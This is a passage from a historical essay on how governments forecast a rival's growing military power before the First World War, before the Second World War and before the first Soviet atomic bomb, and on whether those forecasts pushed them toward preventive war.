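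The German staff was nearly right about the speed of Russian mobilisation. General Yakov Zhilinsky, the Russian chief of staff, promised the French in 1913 that he would have 800,000 men on the German border by the fifteenth day and would advance at once. German planners seem to have expected an attack slightly later, by the twentieth day. But the Russian timetable of 1912 had only 38 or 39 infantry divisions in position on the fifteenth day, about half the number due by the thirty-sixth. Russia could attack early only if it accepted the risk of starting with an incomplete army.

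### How ready the Russians thought they were

In 1913 the French apparently asked whether the troops in the Warsaw district could make a surprise attack on Germany, and the Russians replied that they could not. Only three of the district's ten infantry divisions were free to move immediately, because the others had to man fortresses and watch the Austrian border. An advance on Berlin with all available troops would have exposed Poland to attack from both sides. The Russians had some reason to stress the difficulties, since their ally wanted them to do more, but the shortage of free divisions was real.

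Russian ministers were no more confident in July 1914. Alexander Krivoshein, the agriculture minister, told his colleagues on 24 July that rearmament was unfinished, according to the memoirs of Pyotr Bark, Kokovtsov's successor as finance minister. Krivoshein doubted that Russia would ever equal Germany and Austria-Hungary in modern equipment, but he still wanted to stand firm because years of caution had failed to placate them.

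Russia had given way over Bosnia in 1909 and acted with some restraint in the Balkan Wars, but it did not give way in 1914. This is puzzling if Russia was the rising power, because a rising state gains from delay. It should make concessions and avoid giving its rival a pretext until it has grown stronger. Jack Levy and William Mulligan's *Shifting Power, Preventive Logic, and the Response of the Target* (2017) examines this problem from the side of the state that may be attacked.

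Krivoshein's argument suggests one reason a count of divisions was not enough to forecast Russian strength. Each concession gains time, but it may also lose the rising state an ally or lead its rival to expect more concessions. Had Russia abandoned Serbia, it might have reached 1917 with a larger army and fewer allies. A forecast therefore also had to include what Russia would give up while its army grew.

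### What the war showed

The Russian First Army crossed into East Prussia on 17 August 1914, about two and a half weeks after mobilisation began. By the end of the month the Germans had destroyed the Russian Second Army at Tannenberg. Luntinen defends Zhilinsky's promise as consistent with his plans and blames the disaster on incompetent execution. He considers the Russian army of 1914 equal to the Austrian one and not entirely hopeless against the German one.

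Russia's defeats are good evidence against treating a Russian division as the equal of a German one. They are much weaker evidence about how strong Russia would have been by 1917, because Russia fought without most of the guns, men and railways that the forecast was based on. With more time, Russia might have gained better equipment but not better generals, and it might also have had another revolution.

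Russia's endurance is just as hard to interpret. Russia mobilised 15 or 16 million men and by 1917 had 202 infantry divisions, more than twice as many as in 1914. Markevich and Harrison calculate that national income had fallen by nearly a fifth by then, and judge that the economy held up somewhat better than earlier scholars had believed. Germany still won the war in the east. Neither the mobilisation nor the defeat is much evidence of how Russia would have grown in peace.

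The later growth figures cannot show whether the forecast was accurate either, because a world war, a civil war and a famine intervened. At the pre-war rate, Russian output would have risen by about 60 per cent between 1913 and 1928. Output within Soviet borders rose by just under 10 per cent.

### Whether the danger was real

Dale Copeland makes the strongest case for taking the German fear seriously. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), he distinguishes a state's military power from its economic power and its potential power (the population, territory and resources it could eventually draw on). In his theory, the most dangerous state leads in military power but trails in potential, because its leaders can expect a deep decline that arming or finding allies will only postpone. Copeland places Germany in this position in 1914 and thinks its leaders deliberately brought on a major war while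 they could still win.

The population figures support his argument. No German policy could have closed a gap of 90 million people, and the Great Programme was an obvious way for Russia to turn some of those extra people into soldiers. His argument is weaker on timing. Russia had possessed this potential for decades, and at pre-war growth rates its output per head was not catching up with Germany's. German leaders had to believe that Russia was about to convert its size into strength much more efficiently than before. They had some grounds for this in Russia's army plans but few in its economic record.

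Others find that Germany helped to create the trend it feared. By Brose's figures, German army spending rose by half between 1912 and 1913, from £52.1 million to £78.3 million, while Russian spending rose by about an eighth, from £67.6 million to £75.8 million. Germany and Austria-Hungary together spent 70 per cent as much on their armies as France and Russia did in 1912, and 94 per cent as much in 1913. Brose concludes that this build-up forced France and Russia to respond. On his account, Russia's Great Programme was partly a response to Germany's army laws, so German planners were wrong if they took it as evidence of a rise that would have happened anyway.

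Brose's figures are in pounds, and a pound probably paid for more soldiers in Russia than in Germany, so they understate Russia's military effort. Russia also had its own reasons to rearm after 1905 and 1909. Even so, the figures count against the claim that Germany was already losing ground in 1913.

Mark Harrison's *Myths of the Great War* (2015) describes the German and Austrian leaders as rational pessimists, who did not expect to win but thought peace would leave them worse off than war. Harrison also believes that Germans and Russians both overestimated how far Russia was already ahead. This claim is hard to reconcile with Wohlforth's evidence that most German officials still thought little of Russia's existing strength.

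Harrison's emphasis on the losses from war is more useful. He cites Moltke, who expected years before the war that even a victorious Germany would end a long struggle exhausted. In the simple calculation used earlier, if the losses from war are 30 out of 100 instead of 10, a strike makes sense only if the chance of winning is expected to fall by more than 30 percentage points. Leaders who expected a ruinous war had to forecast a much steeper decline to justify it, which was harder to support with the evidence they had.

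The banker Max Warburg, by contrast, told the Kaiser that Germany should wait because every year of peace made it stronger. He was right in absolute terms, since at pre-war growth rates German output would have been 12 per cent larger by 1917 and 64 per cent larger by 1930. Germany was also growing faster than France and Russia combined, which would answer an objection from Moltke that what mattered was its strength relative to its rivals.

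### A good year for everyone

In *Better Now Than Later*, Jack Snyder (2014) raises a different difficulty, that all the continental great powers regarded 1914 as a favourable moment for war. This should be impossible in a contest between two states. If Germany's chance of winning will fall from 60 to 40 per cent, Russia's will rise from 40 to 60, so Russia should want to wait.

Snyder's answer is that worries about allies and conditions at home shaped each power's calculations, according to his research institute's summary, *Jack Snyder in International Security on the Origins of World War I* (SIWPS, Columbia University). Suppose that Russia would have a 60 per cent chance of winning in 1917 with French help but only 10 per cent without it, and that its leaders put the chance of French help at 50 per cent. Their expected chance of winning is then 35 per cent, and fighting in 1914 with France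 on their side looks better than waiting. If German leaders have similar doubts about whether Austria-Hungary will hold together, they too will prefer an early war. Both governments can reason sensibly from their own fears, although they cannot both be right about the trend.

In staff talks with Russia from the 1890s on, the French repeatedly worried that Russia would send its main force against Austria-Hungary and leave them to face Germany alone. They paid for Russian railways largely to prevent this. As late as 1913, Joseph Joffre, the French chief of staff, could not persuade his Russian counterpart, Zhilinsky, to move the troops that Russia held back to guard against Sweden and Turkey.

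Levy challenged Snyder's premise in *Everyone’s Favorite Year for War—or Not?* (Snyder and Levy 2015). Levy and Mulligan explain that Russia is the difficult case because it had the most to gain from a few more years of peace. Krivoshein's speech fits Levy's view. He preferred the risk of war in 1914 to another retreat, but nothing in the speech suggests he would have chosen 1914 over 1917. If Russia accepted war without favouring the date, much of the paradox disappears, and the German belief that Russia would gain by waiting was correct.

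### What observers saw and what they inferred

Poor observation explains little of the error. The Duma debated the army programme, and Berlin knew of the railway agreement within months. If the German staff exaggerated the planned growth, so did French observers, who had better access and good reason to look for weaknesses before France lent more money. In 1913 France's financial agent reported that something formidable was under way.

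The attachés also recorded Russia's weaknesses. Luntinen found many comments in their reports on wasted training time, elderly generals and corrupt administration. The attachés reported revolutionary agitation in some units after 1905, though it was soon no longer visible. They failed to grasp how these defects might combine in a long war. Alfred Knox, a British attaché, came closer than most. When a Bulgarian colleague estimated that Russia could assemble its armies by the seventeenth day, Knox objected that the estimate did not allow for incompetent railway staffs or for troops who never practised boarding trains.

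The German General Staff went wrong mainly in what it inferred from visible facts. It treated Russia's 1917 target as the date on which the Russian army would be finished, and a rise in numbers as an equal rise in fighting power. Its most doubtful assumption was that Germany could not keep pace. By May 1914 the German parliament was clearly unwilling to pay for a larger army, which seemed to confirm this. But Germany was not calling up all the men its conscription law allowed, and it had more than twice Russia's output per head to tax. The staff treated a political limit as permanent, though only a year earlier the same parliament had approved the largest peacetime army increase in German history.

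## Estimates of German, Soviet and American strength, 1933–1941

Germany had gone to war in 1914 with a rival it expected to become stronger, but twenty years later it was itself the rising power. Adolf Hitler became chancellor in January 1933 and withdrew Germany from the League of Nations that October. His government began enlarging the army, which the Treaty of Versailles had limited to 100,000 men. Britain and France could have used force while that army was small, but they waited until September 1939, when it could field about a hundred divisions.

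British leaders were convinced as early as 1933 that Germany was rearming aggressively, according to HistoryNet's review of a book by the historian Joseph Maiolo, so ignorance does not explain the delay. Poor intelligence then led Hitler's opponents to overestimate the size of the military he was building. Unlike the German General Staff's overestimate of Russia's future strength, an overestimate of a rival's present strength gives leaders less reason to strike early, because an immediate war looks harder to win.

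### The Rhineland, March 1936

On 7 March 1936 German troops marched into the Rhineland, the part of western Germany that the treaties of Versailles and Locarno barred them from entering. The French foreign minister, Pierre-Étienne Flandin, called for "decisive measures". New America's *Remembering the Rhineland* recounts that British leaders refused to support him and that his proposal then went no further.

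French military intelligence estimated that Germany had about 295,000 men in the Rhineland, a figure that counted police, labour-service men and members of Nazi party formations such as the SA and SS as soldiers. Historians usually put the real force at some 22,000 troops and 14,000 armed police, about an eighth of the French estimate. Only three battalions, perhaps 3,000 men, advanced to garrison towns west of the Rhine.

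The French army also had no plan for a small expedition. General Maurice Gamelin, its chief of staff, told ministers that they would have to mobilise, which was unappealing a few weeks before an election. An estimate of 295,000 suited generals who did not want to act, so it is hard to tell whether the number caused their reluctance or merely justified it.

New America's essay questions the common criticism that Britain's refusal wasted a chance to stop Hitler with few losses. British leaders had a reason to hold back that did not depend on relative military strength. They feared that military action would leave the German problem unsolved and produce a settlement that nobody regarded as legitimate. A French advance would have pushed back a few thousand men without reducing Germany's population or industry, and France had already occupied the Ruhr in 1923 without any lasting gain in security.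 A strike in 1936 might have delayed German rearmament by a year or two, or it might have brought Hitler down. Nobody can say which, and the case for a missed opportunity depends heavily on the assumption that Hitler would have fallen.

### The German air force and Munich

By 1938 British ministers feared German bombers more than German infantry. The American defence analyst Jeffrey Record lists fear of bombing and a misjudgement of the Nazi air threat among the many constraints that made appeasement attractive.

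In 1937, British planners estimated the possible effects of a German air offensive, and their forecast still shaped official thinking during the Munich crisis. They assumed that Germany could drop 600 tons of bombs a day for sixty days, and that each ton would cause fifty casualties, a third of them fatal. This implied 1.8 million casualties, including 600,000 dead. German air attacks killed about 60,000 civilians in Britain during the whole war.

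On 1 August 1938 the German air force had 2,928 aircraft, of which 1,669 were ready for combat. Only 582 of its 1,157 bombers were ready. To drop 600 tons a day on Britain for two months, each of the 582 would have had to deliver slightly more than a ton every day, without losses. They would also have had to fly from bases in Germany, which were too far from Britain for fighters to escort them. General Hellmuth Felmy, whose command would have carried out the attack, reported in September 1938 that he could not wage a decisive air war against Britain with the means he had.

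An exact count of German bombers would not have corrected the British estimate of German air power, because half of them could not fly and the rest could do much less damage than the planners assumed. The French had made a similar mistake over the Rhineland when they counted men in uniform as trained soldiers.

At Munich, at the end of September, Britain and France agreed that Germany could take the Sudetenland, the border region that held Czechoslovakia's fortifications.

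### Whether Britain was buying time

Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue that British leaders used appeasement to postpone war with Germany until the balance of power improved. On their account, British leaders understood the Nazi danger and did not expect concessions to prevent war, contrary to the familiar picture that they trusted Hitler. These leaders believed that the balance had already shifted in Germany's favour by the time of the Rhineland crisis, and that British rearmament would reverse the shift by the end of the decade.

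The argument for waiting until one is stronger reverses the argument for preventive war, and it is only as good as the estimate of present strength. As an invented example, suppose that Britain and France had an 80 per cent chance of winning a war in 1936 and would have a 55 per cent chance in 1939, but their leaders put the chances at 45 and 60 per cent. If the leaders expected a war in either case, they would compare only the chances of winning, and they would wait. Their forecast for 1939 would be nearly right, but misjudging 1936 would have reduced their real chance of winning from 80 to 55 per cent. The known errors about the Rhineland and the bombers would have misled leaders in the same direction.

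Andrew Barros, Talbot Imlay and Evan Resnick replied to the article in an exchange in the same journal, published as *Correspondence* (Barros, Imlay and colleagues, 2009). The conduct of Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from 1937, is an obvious difficulty for the thesis. After first meeting Hitler, he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed to be a man whose word one could rely on. He came back from Munich with a signed declaration that Britain and Germany would settle their disputes by consultation, and spoke of "peace for our time". He may have said this partly for the public, but he had no need to mislead his sister.

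The pace of British rearmament is also hard to reconcile with the thesis that ministers were buying time for a war they thought certain. Chamberlain's government did not commit itself to a large army for the Continent until early 1939, and did not introduce conscription until that April. Defenders of the thesis can answer that the Treasury expected a long war and wanted to preserve the money to pay for it. An intermediate reading is that Chamberlain built up the air force gradually in the hope of deterring Germany altogether, and so was waiting for a better military balance without regarding war as inevitable. This fits his spending on aircraft and his hopes at Munich better than either trust in Germany or a policy of pure delay.

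The British forecast that delay would improve the military balance was right about air power but wrong about land power. The Royal Air Force had about five squadrons of modern fighters at the time of the Munich agreement and 26 by the following summer. Its radar chain grew from a few stations around the Thames estuary to cover most of the eastern and southern coasts. On land, Germany eliminated the Czechoslovak army without a battle and took over its equipment, and three of the ten armoured divisions that invaded France in May 1940 were equipped with Czech-built tanks. Delay helped Britain defend itself but probably left France worse off, although British leaders had needed both countries to survive.

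### What the Germans expected to find in the Soviet Union

German leaders made the opposite error about the Soviet Union. When the army command first discussed an attack in July 1940, it estimated that there were 50 to 75 good Soviet divisions in Europe and thought 80 to 100 German divisions would be enough. It had raised its figures by the time of the invasion on 22 June 1941, but they were still far too low. Most of the estimates and later counts in the table come from Geoffrey Megargee's *Rejecting Catastrophe*. The tank figures are the ones historians commonly cite.

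| | German expectation | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Men in the Red Army | 2 million | Over 5 million |
| Divisions | About 200 | 401 on 1 August 1941, after the loss of 46 |
| Tanks | About 10,000 | About 23,000, many in poor repair |
| Reserves | Too few to replace the armies near the border | 5.3 million more men called up by 1 July |
| Length of the campaign | 11 to 14 weeks | Nearly four years |

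Seven weeks into the invasion of the Soviet Union, Franz Halder, chief of the army General Staff, wrote in his diary on 11 August 1941 that the Germans had expected about 200 enemy divisions and had already counted 360. He added that the new divisions were badly armed and often badly led, but "if we smash a dozen of them, the Russians simply put up another dozen".

Halder was surprised because German intelligence had underestimated both the size of the existing Soviet army and how fast it could grow. By 1 August the Soviet government had formed 144 new divisions and lost 46. If 401 remained, it must have started with about 303. German intelligence had therefore missed roughly a hundred existing divisions and had not foreseen the 144 formed within six weeks. The second error did more damage, because the German plan assumed that the Soviet Union could not replace the armies it lost near the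 frontier. David Glantz and Jonathan House, quoted in *Hitler's Soviet delusion*, put the number of trained Soviet reservists at 14 million and the number of trained German replacements at 321,000.

Megargee also notes that although the Germans underestimated the Red Army as a whole, they overestimated the number of units in its western districts by 30 to 50 per cent. Both errors made the invasion plan look better. If most of a small army stood close to the border, the German armoured divisions could surround and destroy it there, and few Soviet forces would remain farther east.

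The Soviet Union was a closed state, and German intelligence knew little about how it was run. Military History Visualized's *Operation Barbarossa* quotes a German report which assumed that Marshal Voroshilov headed the armed forces and "probably" had a general staff to assist him. The Germans filled the gaps in their knowledge with what they already believed, where a cautious staff might have concluded that it could not exclude large reserves. They had some evidence of weakness in Stalin's purge of his officers and in the Red Army's poor performance in Poland and in its first attacks on Finland, but they disregarded how quickly it had learned from its mistakes and gone on to defeat the Finns. They also believed that the Soviet state would fall apart after one defeat, although officers who served a dictatorship themselves had little reason to think another so fragile. Megargee can find no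 explanation for this belief except racism.

The same beliefs made the Germans slower to correct their estimates once the war began. On 3 July Halder wrote that Germany had probably won the campaign within fourteen days, and on 23 July he expected to reach the Volga by early October. His doubts of 11 August soon passed. Halder had a reputation to protect, and Megargee warns that he edited his diary heavily after the war. George Blau, who wrote the US Army's study of the campaign, acknowledged that Halder supplied one of the monographs behind it. The entry of 3 July embarrassed Halder, so he is unlikely to have invented it. The August entry is more flattering because it shows him facing the facts, but the Soviet figures support it.

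### How far the German attack was preventive

According to Megargee, most German generals saw the Soviet Union as a long-term threat to Germany's existence but believed it was so weak internally that it would collapse under a single attack. Dale Copeland attributes the war of 1914 to Germany's fear of Russian growth, and he applies the same theory to Hitler's war. Soviet industry had grown rapidly under Stalin, and the Red Army was recovering from the purges, so a German leader who expected conflict sooner or later could reasonably prefer to fight in 1941 rather than in 1944.

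Hitler and other German leaders also had reasons for invading the Soviet Union that did not depend on its power growing. Hitler told his senior commanders on 30 March 1941 that this would be a war of extermination between races. The army and the food ministry wanted Soviet grain for German civilians, the SS planned to settle Germans on the land, and all of them wanted to destroy Jews and Communists. Hitler also hoped that defeating the Soviet Union would persuade Britain to stop fighting. German propaganda presented the invasion as a response to an imminent Soviet attack, but General Erich Marcks, who drew up an early invasion plan in August 1940, had regretted that the Russians would not do Germany the favour of attacking.

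The preventive motive was therefore present but secondary, and the underestimate encouraged war mainly by reducing the losses that leaders expected from it. In the earlier calculation, if leaders expect to lose 2 points out of 100 in a war rather than 10, an expected decline of slightly more than two points justifies a strike. German leaders who expected a three-month campaign could therefore justify an attack with only a slight fear of decline, and those who wanted conquest for its own sake had a reason to attack without any such fear.

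*Hitler's Soviet delusion* reports Hitler's alleged remark that he would have decided differently about attacking the Soviet Union had he known that General Heinz Guderian's pre-war tank figures were correct. The story comes from Guderian's memoirs and flatters Guderian. It is also odd, because Guderian's pre-war book had put Soviet tanks at about 10,000, roughly what the army itself assumed in 1941. Better intelligence might have shaken the generals' confidence, but the alleged remark is poor evidence that it would have changed Hitler's mind.

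### Japan's forecast of the American fleet

Japanese leaders had far better information about the country they planned to attack, because the United States was enlarging its fleet in public. EBSCO's *United States Begins Building a Two-Ocean Navy* describes the two-ocean fleet as one of a series of rallying cries that supporters of naval expansion used to seek public backing. In July 1940 Congress authorised another 1.3 million tons of warships in a public law that Japanese officials could read.

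Japanese admirals had long judged naval strength by ratios. The naval treaties between the wars had allowed Japan six tons of major warships for every ten allowed the United States. Japanese planners hoped to wear down the American fleet with submarines and light forces as it crossed the Pacific. They tested this plan repeatedly in war games but never found the Americans quickly enough to make it work, according to *American Calculations of Battleline Strength, 1941-2*. The six-to-ten ratio therefore seemed dangerous to them, and Japan left the treaty system in 1936.

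By late 1941 the ratio of Japanese to American naval strength had improved to about seven to ten, or 7.5 to ten excluding obsolete ships. *Estimate of the Situation Prior to Outbreak of War*, one of the studies that Japanese officers compiled for the US Army after 1945, gives the Japanese navy's forecast. Even on the most optimistic view, Japan would have about half the American strength in 1943 and 30 per cent or less in 1944. Japan could build at most 300,000 tons of warships a year if it devoted all its resources to them. American yards could build more than three times as much, and five or six times as much with mass production.

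Ships already on order would have produced much of this decline. At the end of 1941 the United States had more than 1.9 million tons under construction or planned, while Japan had less than 320,000. The Japanese fleet was then slightly over a million tons, so a ratio of seven to ten implies about 1.4 million for the United States. Adding the ships on order gives Japan 1.3 million tons and the United States 3.3 million, a ratio of about 40 per cent. The rest of the forecast decline depended on how fast the United States could build ships once at war.

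The study also gives forecasts of aircraft production. For Japan, it lists only the navy's aircraft but adds that the army expected to receive about as many, so the Japanese forecasts below are double the navy's figures.

| | US forecast | US actual | Japanese forecast | Japanese actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 47,900 | 47,836 | 8,000 | 8,861 |
| 1943 | 85,000 | 85,898 | 16,000 | 16,693 |
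| 1944 | Over 100,000 | 96,318 | 24,000 | 28,180 |

These forecasts are implausibly accurate, since nobody in Tokyo in 1941 could have predicted American output for the following year to within 0.2 per cent. The officers probably had post-war production figures in front of them when they wrote the study, and may have confused what the navy expected with what they later learned. The naval ratios come from the same study, so they are somewhat suspect too.

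Statements from the time support the direction of the forecast, though not its exact numbers. On 1 November 1941 the navy minister, Shigetaro Shimada, told a conference of ministers and commanders that the navy had a very good chance in the early operations, but that shortages of materials and Japan's weak industry would make it hard to have any confidence in victory if the war went into a third year. Four days later General Gen Sugiyama, the army's chief of staff, said that Japan could not keep pace with the United States in an arms race, especially in aircraft. He also reported that the Western powers had increased their troops eightfold in Malaya and fourfold in the Philippines since war began in Europe.

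The naval balance shifted as expected. American forces gained the strategic advantage in 1943, as Berg and McBride (2022) note, while new battleships and carriers were joining the fleet. In June 1944 fifteen American carriers with about 900 aircraft met nine Japanese carriers with about half as many. That October Japan sent four carriers with very few aircraft to the battle of Leyte Gulf. Japan's losses account for part of this decline, so the later balance is an imperfect test of a forecast about shipbuilding, but a forecast of 30 per cent in 1944 was clearly not alarmist.

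### The oil forecast

Japan could also measure its own decline in barrels of oil. In late July 1941 its troops moved into southern Indochina, and the United States froze Japanese assets. The Japanese official archive JACAR records that the American government also stopped all oil exports and that fear of running out of resources then spread through the Japanese army. In July the Cabinet Planning Board admitted in *Resources Necessary to be Mobilized for the Execution of War* (1941) that years of effort had failed to make the economy self-sufficient.

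Admiral Osami Nagano, chief of the naval staff, told the emperor that the fleet had enough oil for a year and a half of war. Teiichi Suzuki, president of the Planning Board, thought Japan would collapse within two years because of the blockade. The historian Louis Morton, in *Japan's Decision for War*, stresses that oil was both the main difficulty in preparing for war and the reason Japan was moving towards it.

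On 5 November Suzuki read the emperor and his ministers a 16-page statement on Japan's supplies. The typescript stayed in his safe until his family had the safe opened 22 years after his death, according to The Japan Times' *Papers that pushed for Pacific War revisited* (2013). Suzuki forecast how much oil Japan would get from the Dutch East Indies if it conquered them. The table shows his figures, converted from kilolitres, beside the imports that the US Strategic Bombing Survey counted after the war.

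| Million barrels | Forecast | Actual imports |
|---|---|---|
| First year of war (1942) | 1.9 | 10.5 |
| Second year (1943) | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Third year (1944) | 28.3 | 5.0 |

Suzuki's oil forecast was too low for the first two years, because the Japanese captured the oilfields quickly and repaired them faster than he had expected. Hideki Tojo, the prime minister, announced that the oil problem was solved. But in the third year Japan received less than a fifth of the oil Suzuki had forecast.

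Japan's main difficulty with oil from the Indies was shipping it rather than producing it. A wartime Allied estimate on History Commons put the crude oil available to Japan from the Indies in 1943 at about 55 million barrels, four times what Japan imported that year. Financial History (2020) reports that Japanese tankers were carrying about 1.75 million barrels a month to the home islands in August 1943. American submarines then targeted the oil routes, and by October 1944 the tankers were carrying far less.

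Suzuki was right about what would happen if Japan did nothing under the embargo, or at least nobody in the government refuted him, but he was wrong about the remedy. A war for oil made sense only if Japan could bring the oil home, and that depended on the fleet, whose relative decline the navy had already predicted.

### Why Japan attacked a rival it expected to outgrow it

On 30 November 1941 the former prime minister Fumimaro Konoye asked why Japan could not continue "with broken economic relations but without war". Tojo replied that this would end in gradual impoverishment. By then, according to Morton, most of the leadership saw only two choices, submission or war. In the earlier calculation, if they expected submission to leave Japan with 10 of the 100 at stake, and war to destroy 10 whoever won, war would be the better choice as long as the chance of winning was above 20 per cent. Even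 the many leaders who were not confident of winning could therefore prefer war.

Because the American programme was public, Japanese officers could more easily calculate when their chances would run out. Morton finds that the army and navy both thought delay would be disastrous. They reckoned that by March 1942 American naval superiority and the reinforcements in the Philippines would make the plan extremely hazardous, if not impossible. The weather and the need to finish before a possible Soviet attack in spring also favoured December.

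The case is therefore a serious counterexample to any general claim that visible programmes keep the peace. That claim depends on the rising state stopping construction when its rival threatens war. Japan asked for something similar in September, when its minimum terms included a promise that the United States and Britain would not reinforce their bases in the Far East. But the Americans were building ships against Germany as well as Japan, and Congress would hardly have cancelled them in return for a Japanese promise about Indochina. Japan, in turn, had little reason to trust American promises of oil, because Washington could cut off the supply again once its fleet was ready. This was an almost pure commitment problem, which more information about shipyards would not have solved.

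American codebreakers were also reading Japanese diplomatic messages, so Washington knew in November that it had received Tokyo's final offer. Both governments could see the crisis coming, but neither was willing to make the concessions needed to avoid it, mainly over the withdrawal of Japanese troops from China.

Japanese leaders could not observe in advance how Americans would respond to an attack. They planned a limited war: to seize South-East Asia, fortify a ring of islands and wait for the United States to tire of the losses. Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, who conceived the attack on Pearl Harbor, warned that to win, Japan would have to march into Washington and dictate peace in the White House. According to *Japanese Strategy in the First Phase of the Pacific War*, planners tried to draft an overall strategy, but a reasonable plan was impossible because war with America and Britain was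 "preposterous from the perspective of Japan's national power".

Morton suggests that Japan's greatest error may have been to attack the United States. If Japan had attacked only British and Dutch territory, Roosevelt would have had to ask Congress to go to war over other countries' colonies. In a Gallup poll of February 1941, 56 per cent of Americans favoured an effort to keep Japan out of the Dutch East Indies and Singapore, but only 39 per cent would risk war to do it. The results were public, but the Japanese navy did not trust them, or did not think it could leave American forces in the Philippines beside its supply route while it waited to see whether the United States would fight.

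Japan's hopes also depended on the estimate of Soviet strength that Halder had begun to doubt in August. Its leaders expected Germany to defeat the Soviet Union or at least to dominate Europe, which would keep American forces occupied there. Sugiyama told the conference of 5 November that the Soviet armies and munitions industry had suffered enormous losses. The Red Army began its counter-offensive outside Moscow on 5 December, two days before the attack on Pearl Harbor. A few weeks' delay would have shown Japanese leaders that Germany was not about to win, although they believed they had very few weeks to spare.

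## The first Soviet and Chinese atomic bombs, 1945–1964

Japanese officers in 1941 could read the American shipbuilding programme in a public law. American officials trying to forecast the first Soviet atomic bomb after 1945 had no such document and no agents inside the Soviet Union, and in the summer of 1949 their best guess of the date was almost four years too late. Before China's first test in 1964, they had photographs from aircraft and satellites, and their forecast was off by only a few months. In each case some officials wanted to strike first, and the president decided to wait. The errors made waiting easier, but the presidents would probably have waited without them.

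### Forecasts of a Soviet bomb, 1945–1949

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, knew more than anyone about building atomic weapons but gave some of the worst forecasts. Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* collects three from 1945. In September Groves told the War Department that the Soviet Union would need seven to ten years to build a bomb at a normal peacetime pace. In October he told the House of Representatives that a great power would need five to twenty years, and in November he told the Senate that a programme run in complete secrecy would probably need twenty. According to War on the Rocks, he doubted that Soviet industry could adequately support Soviet scientists.

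Physicists who had met their Soviet colleagues before the war generally expected a bomb sooner. The table combines Gordin's examples with the official estimates that the CIA historian Donald Steury traced in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
|---|---|---|
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | About 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965 |
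| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | About 1951 |
| October 1946 | The CIA's predecessor | Between 1950 and 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | Almost certainly not before 1951, doubtful before 1953 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| July 1948 | CIA | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |
| July 1949 | Joint committee of the agencies | Mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

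The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Official forecasts had therefore become less accurate as analysts did more work on them.

Gordin finds that people with more access to secrets tended to predict a later date for the first Soviet bomb. Unlike most outsiders, Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium. The shortage did slow the Soviet project, but more uranium turned up once governments started looking. Few people had prospected for it before the war because industry had little use for it. Groves also judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal circumstances, but Stalin could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first.

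### What the analysts could see

An atomic bomb needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Engineers make plutonium by running uranium in a reactor. The reactors then available also needed a moderator, a material that slows neutrons enough to keep the reaction going. Very pure graphite works, as does heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen.

The CIA had hoped to follow Soviet progress through published papers, but by March 1948 its field officers were reporting that the Soviets were publishing no useful science of any kind. Its analysts relied instead on pre-war geological surveys of uranium and on the history of the American project. Roscoe Hillenkoetter, the CIA's director, admitted to President Truman in *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) that the agency still had to use American, British and Canadian experience to project its information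 into the future.

In June 1947 the analysts assumed that the Soviets had at most a small pilot reactor, a stage the Americans had reached in December 1942, about 31 months before they tested a bomb. Counting the same interval from June 1947 gives January 1950, which the analysts called the "absolute lower limit" for a Soviet bomb. Steury considers American experience the wrong timetable, because the Soviets had spies, German specialists and the certainty that a bomb would work, but it fitted the Soviet project closely. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, had started his pilot reactor on 25 December 1946, and the American interval counted from that day ends about three weeks before the Soviet test. The close fit was partly luck, since spying sped up the Soviet work while scarce uranium slowed it. But the analysts treated the American pace as a worst case, and their best estimate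 was more than three years later than January 1950.

The analysts' most valuable clue came from a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany. An engineer there reported in December 1946 that the works had begun distilling calcium, which chemists can use to extract uranium metal from ore. It was soon shipping 30 tons a month, while the United States made three to five tons a year. The analysts calculated that this could yield up to 60 tons of uranium a month, far more than the known Soviet reserves could sustain. They concluded that the programme was going badly and did not question their figure for the reserves. By July 1949 the official estimate of Soviet ore supplies had risen to between 570 and 850 tons of uranium oxide a year. The higher figure is equivalent to about 60 tons of metal a month, the rate that the calcium had implied two years earlier.

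Scarce ore was a poor reason to expect a late first Soviet test. The reactor that made plutonium for the first Soviet bomb held about 150 tons of uranium, and in 1947 the analysts already credited the Soviets with 514 tons of oxide. A shortage would limit how many bombs the Soviets could build by the mid-1950s much more than it would delay the first one.

In July 1949 Gordon Arneson of the State Department wrote that the agencies now had reliable intelligence instead of educated guesses. They had proof of a large Soviet heavy-water programme, but not even poor rumours of graphite pure enough for a reactor. If the Soviets were relying on heavy water alone, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. Arneson added that nobody could rule out a graphite reactor, and the agencies kept mid-1950 as the earliest date because they had found what looked like a plutonium extraction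 plant. The Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project* explains that Kurchatov had told Stalin in 1946 that he would use graphite because it was quicker. His graphite reactor had been running for a year when Arneson wrote.

The CIA also gave no weight to Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project, even in July 1950, five months after British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs for it. William Burr (2009), who edited the National Security Archive's documents on the first Soviet test, estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two. Without it, they might have tested in 1950 or 1951, within the range officially forecast in 1946.

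The CIA's estimating office also gave the subject little attention. It wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, by Steury's count, and none dealt solely with atomic energy. Berlin and the Italian elections seemed more urgent.

### How the Americans detected the test

The Air Force had an interim detection network running by spring 1949, although analysts did not expect a Soviet test for at least another year. On 3 September one of its weather planes flew from Japan to Alaska with filters for trapping radioactive dust, and technicians found traces on them. This was the network's 112th alert, and natural events such as earthquakes had caused the other 111.

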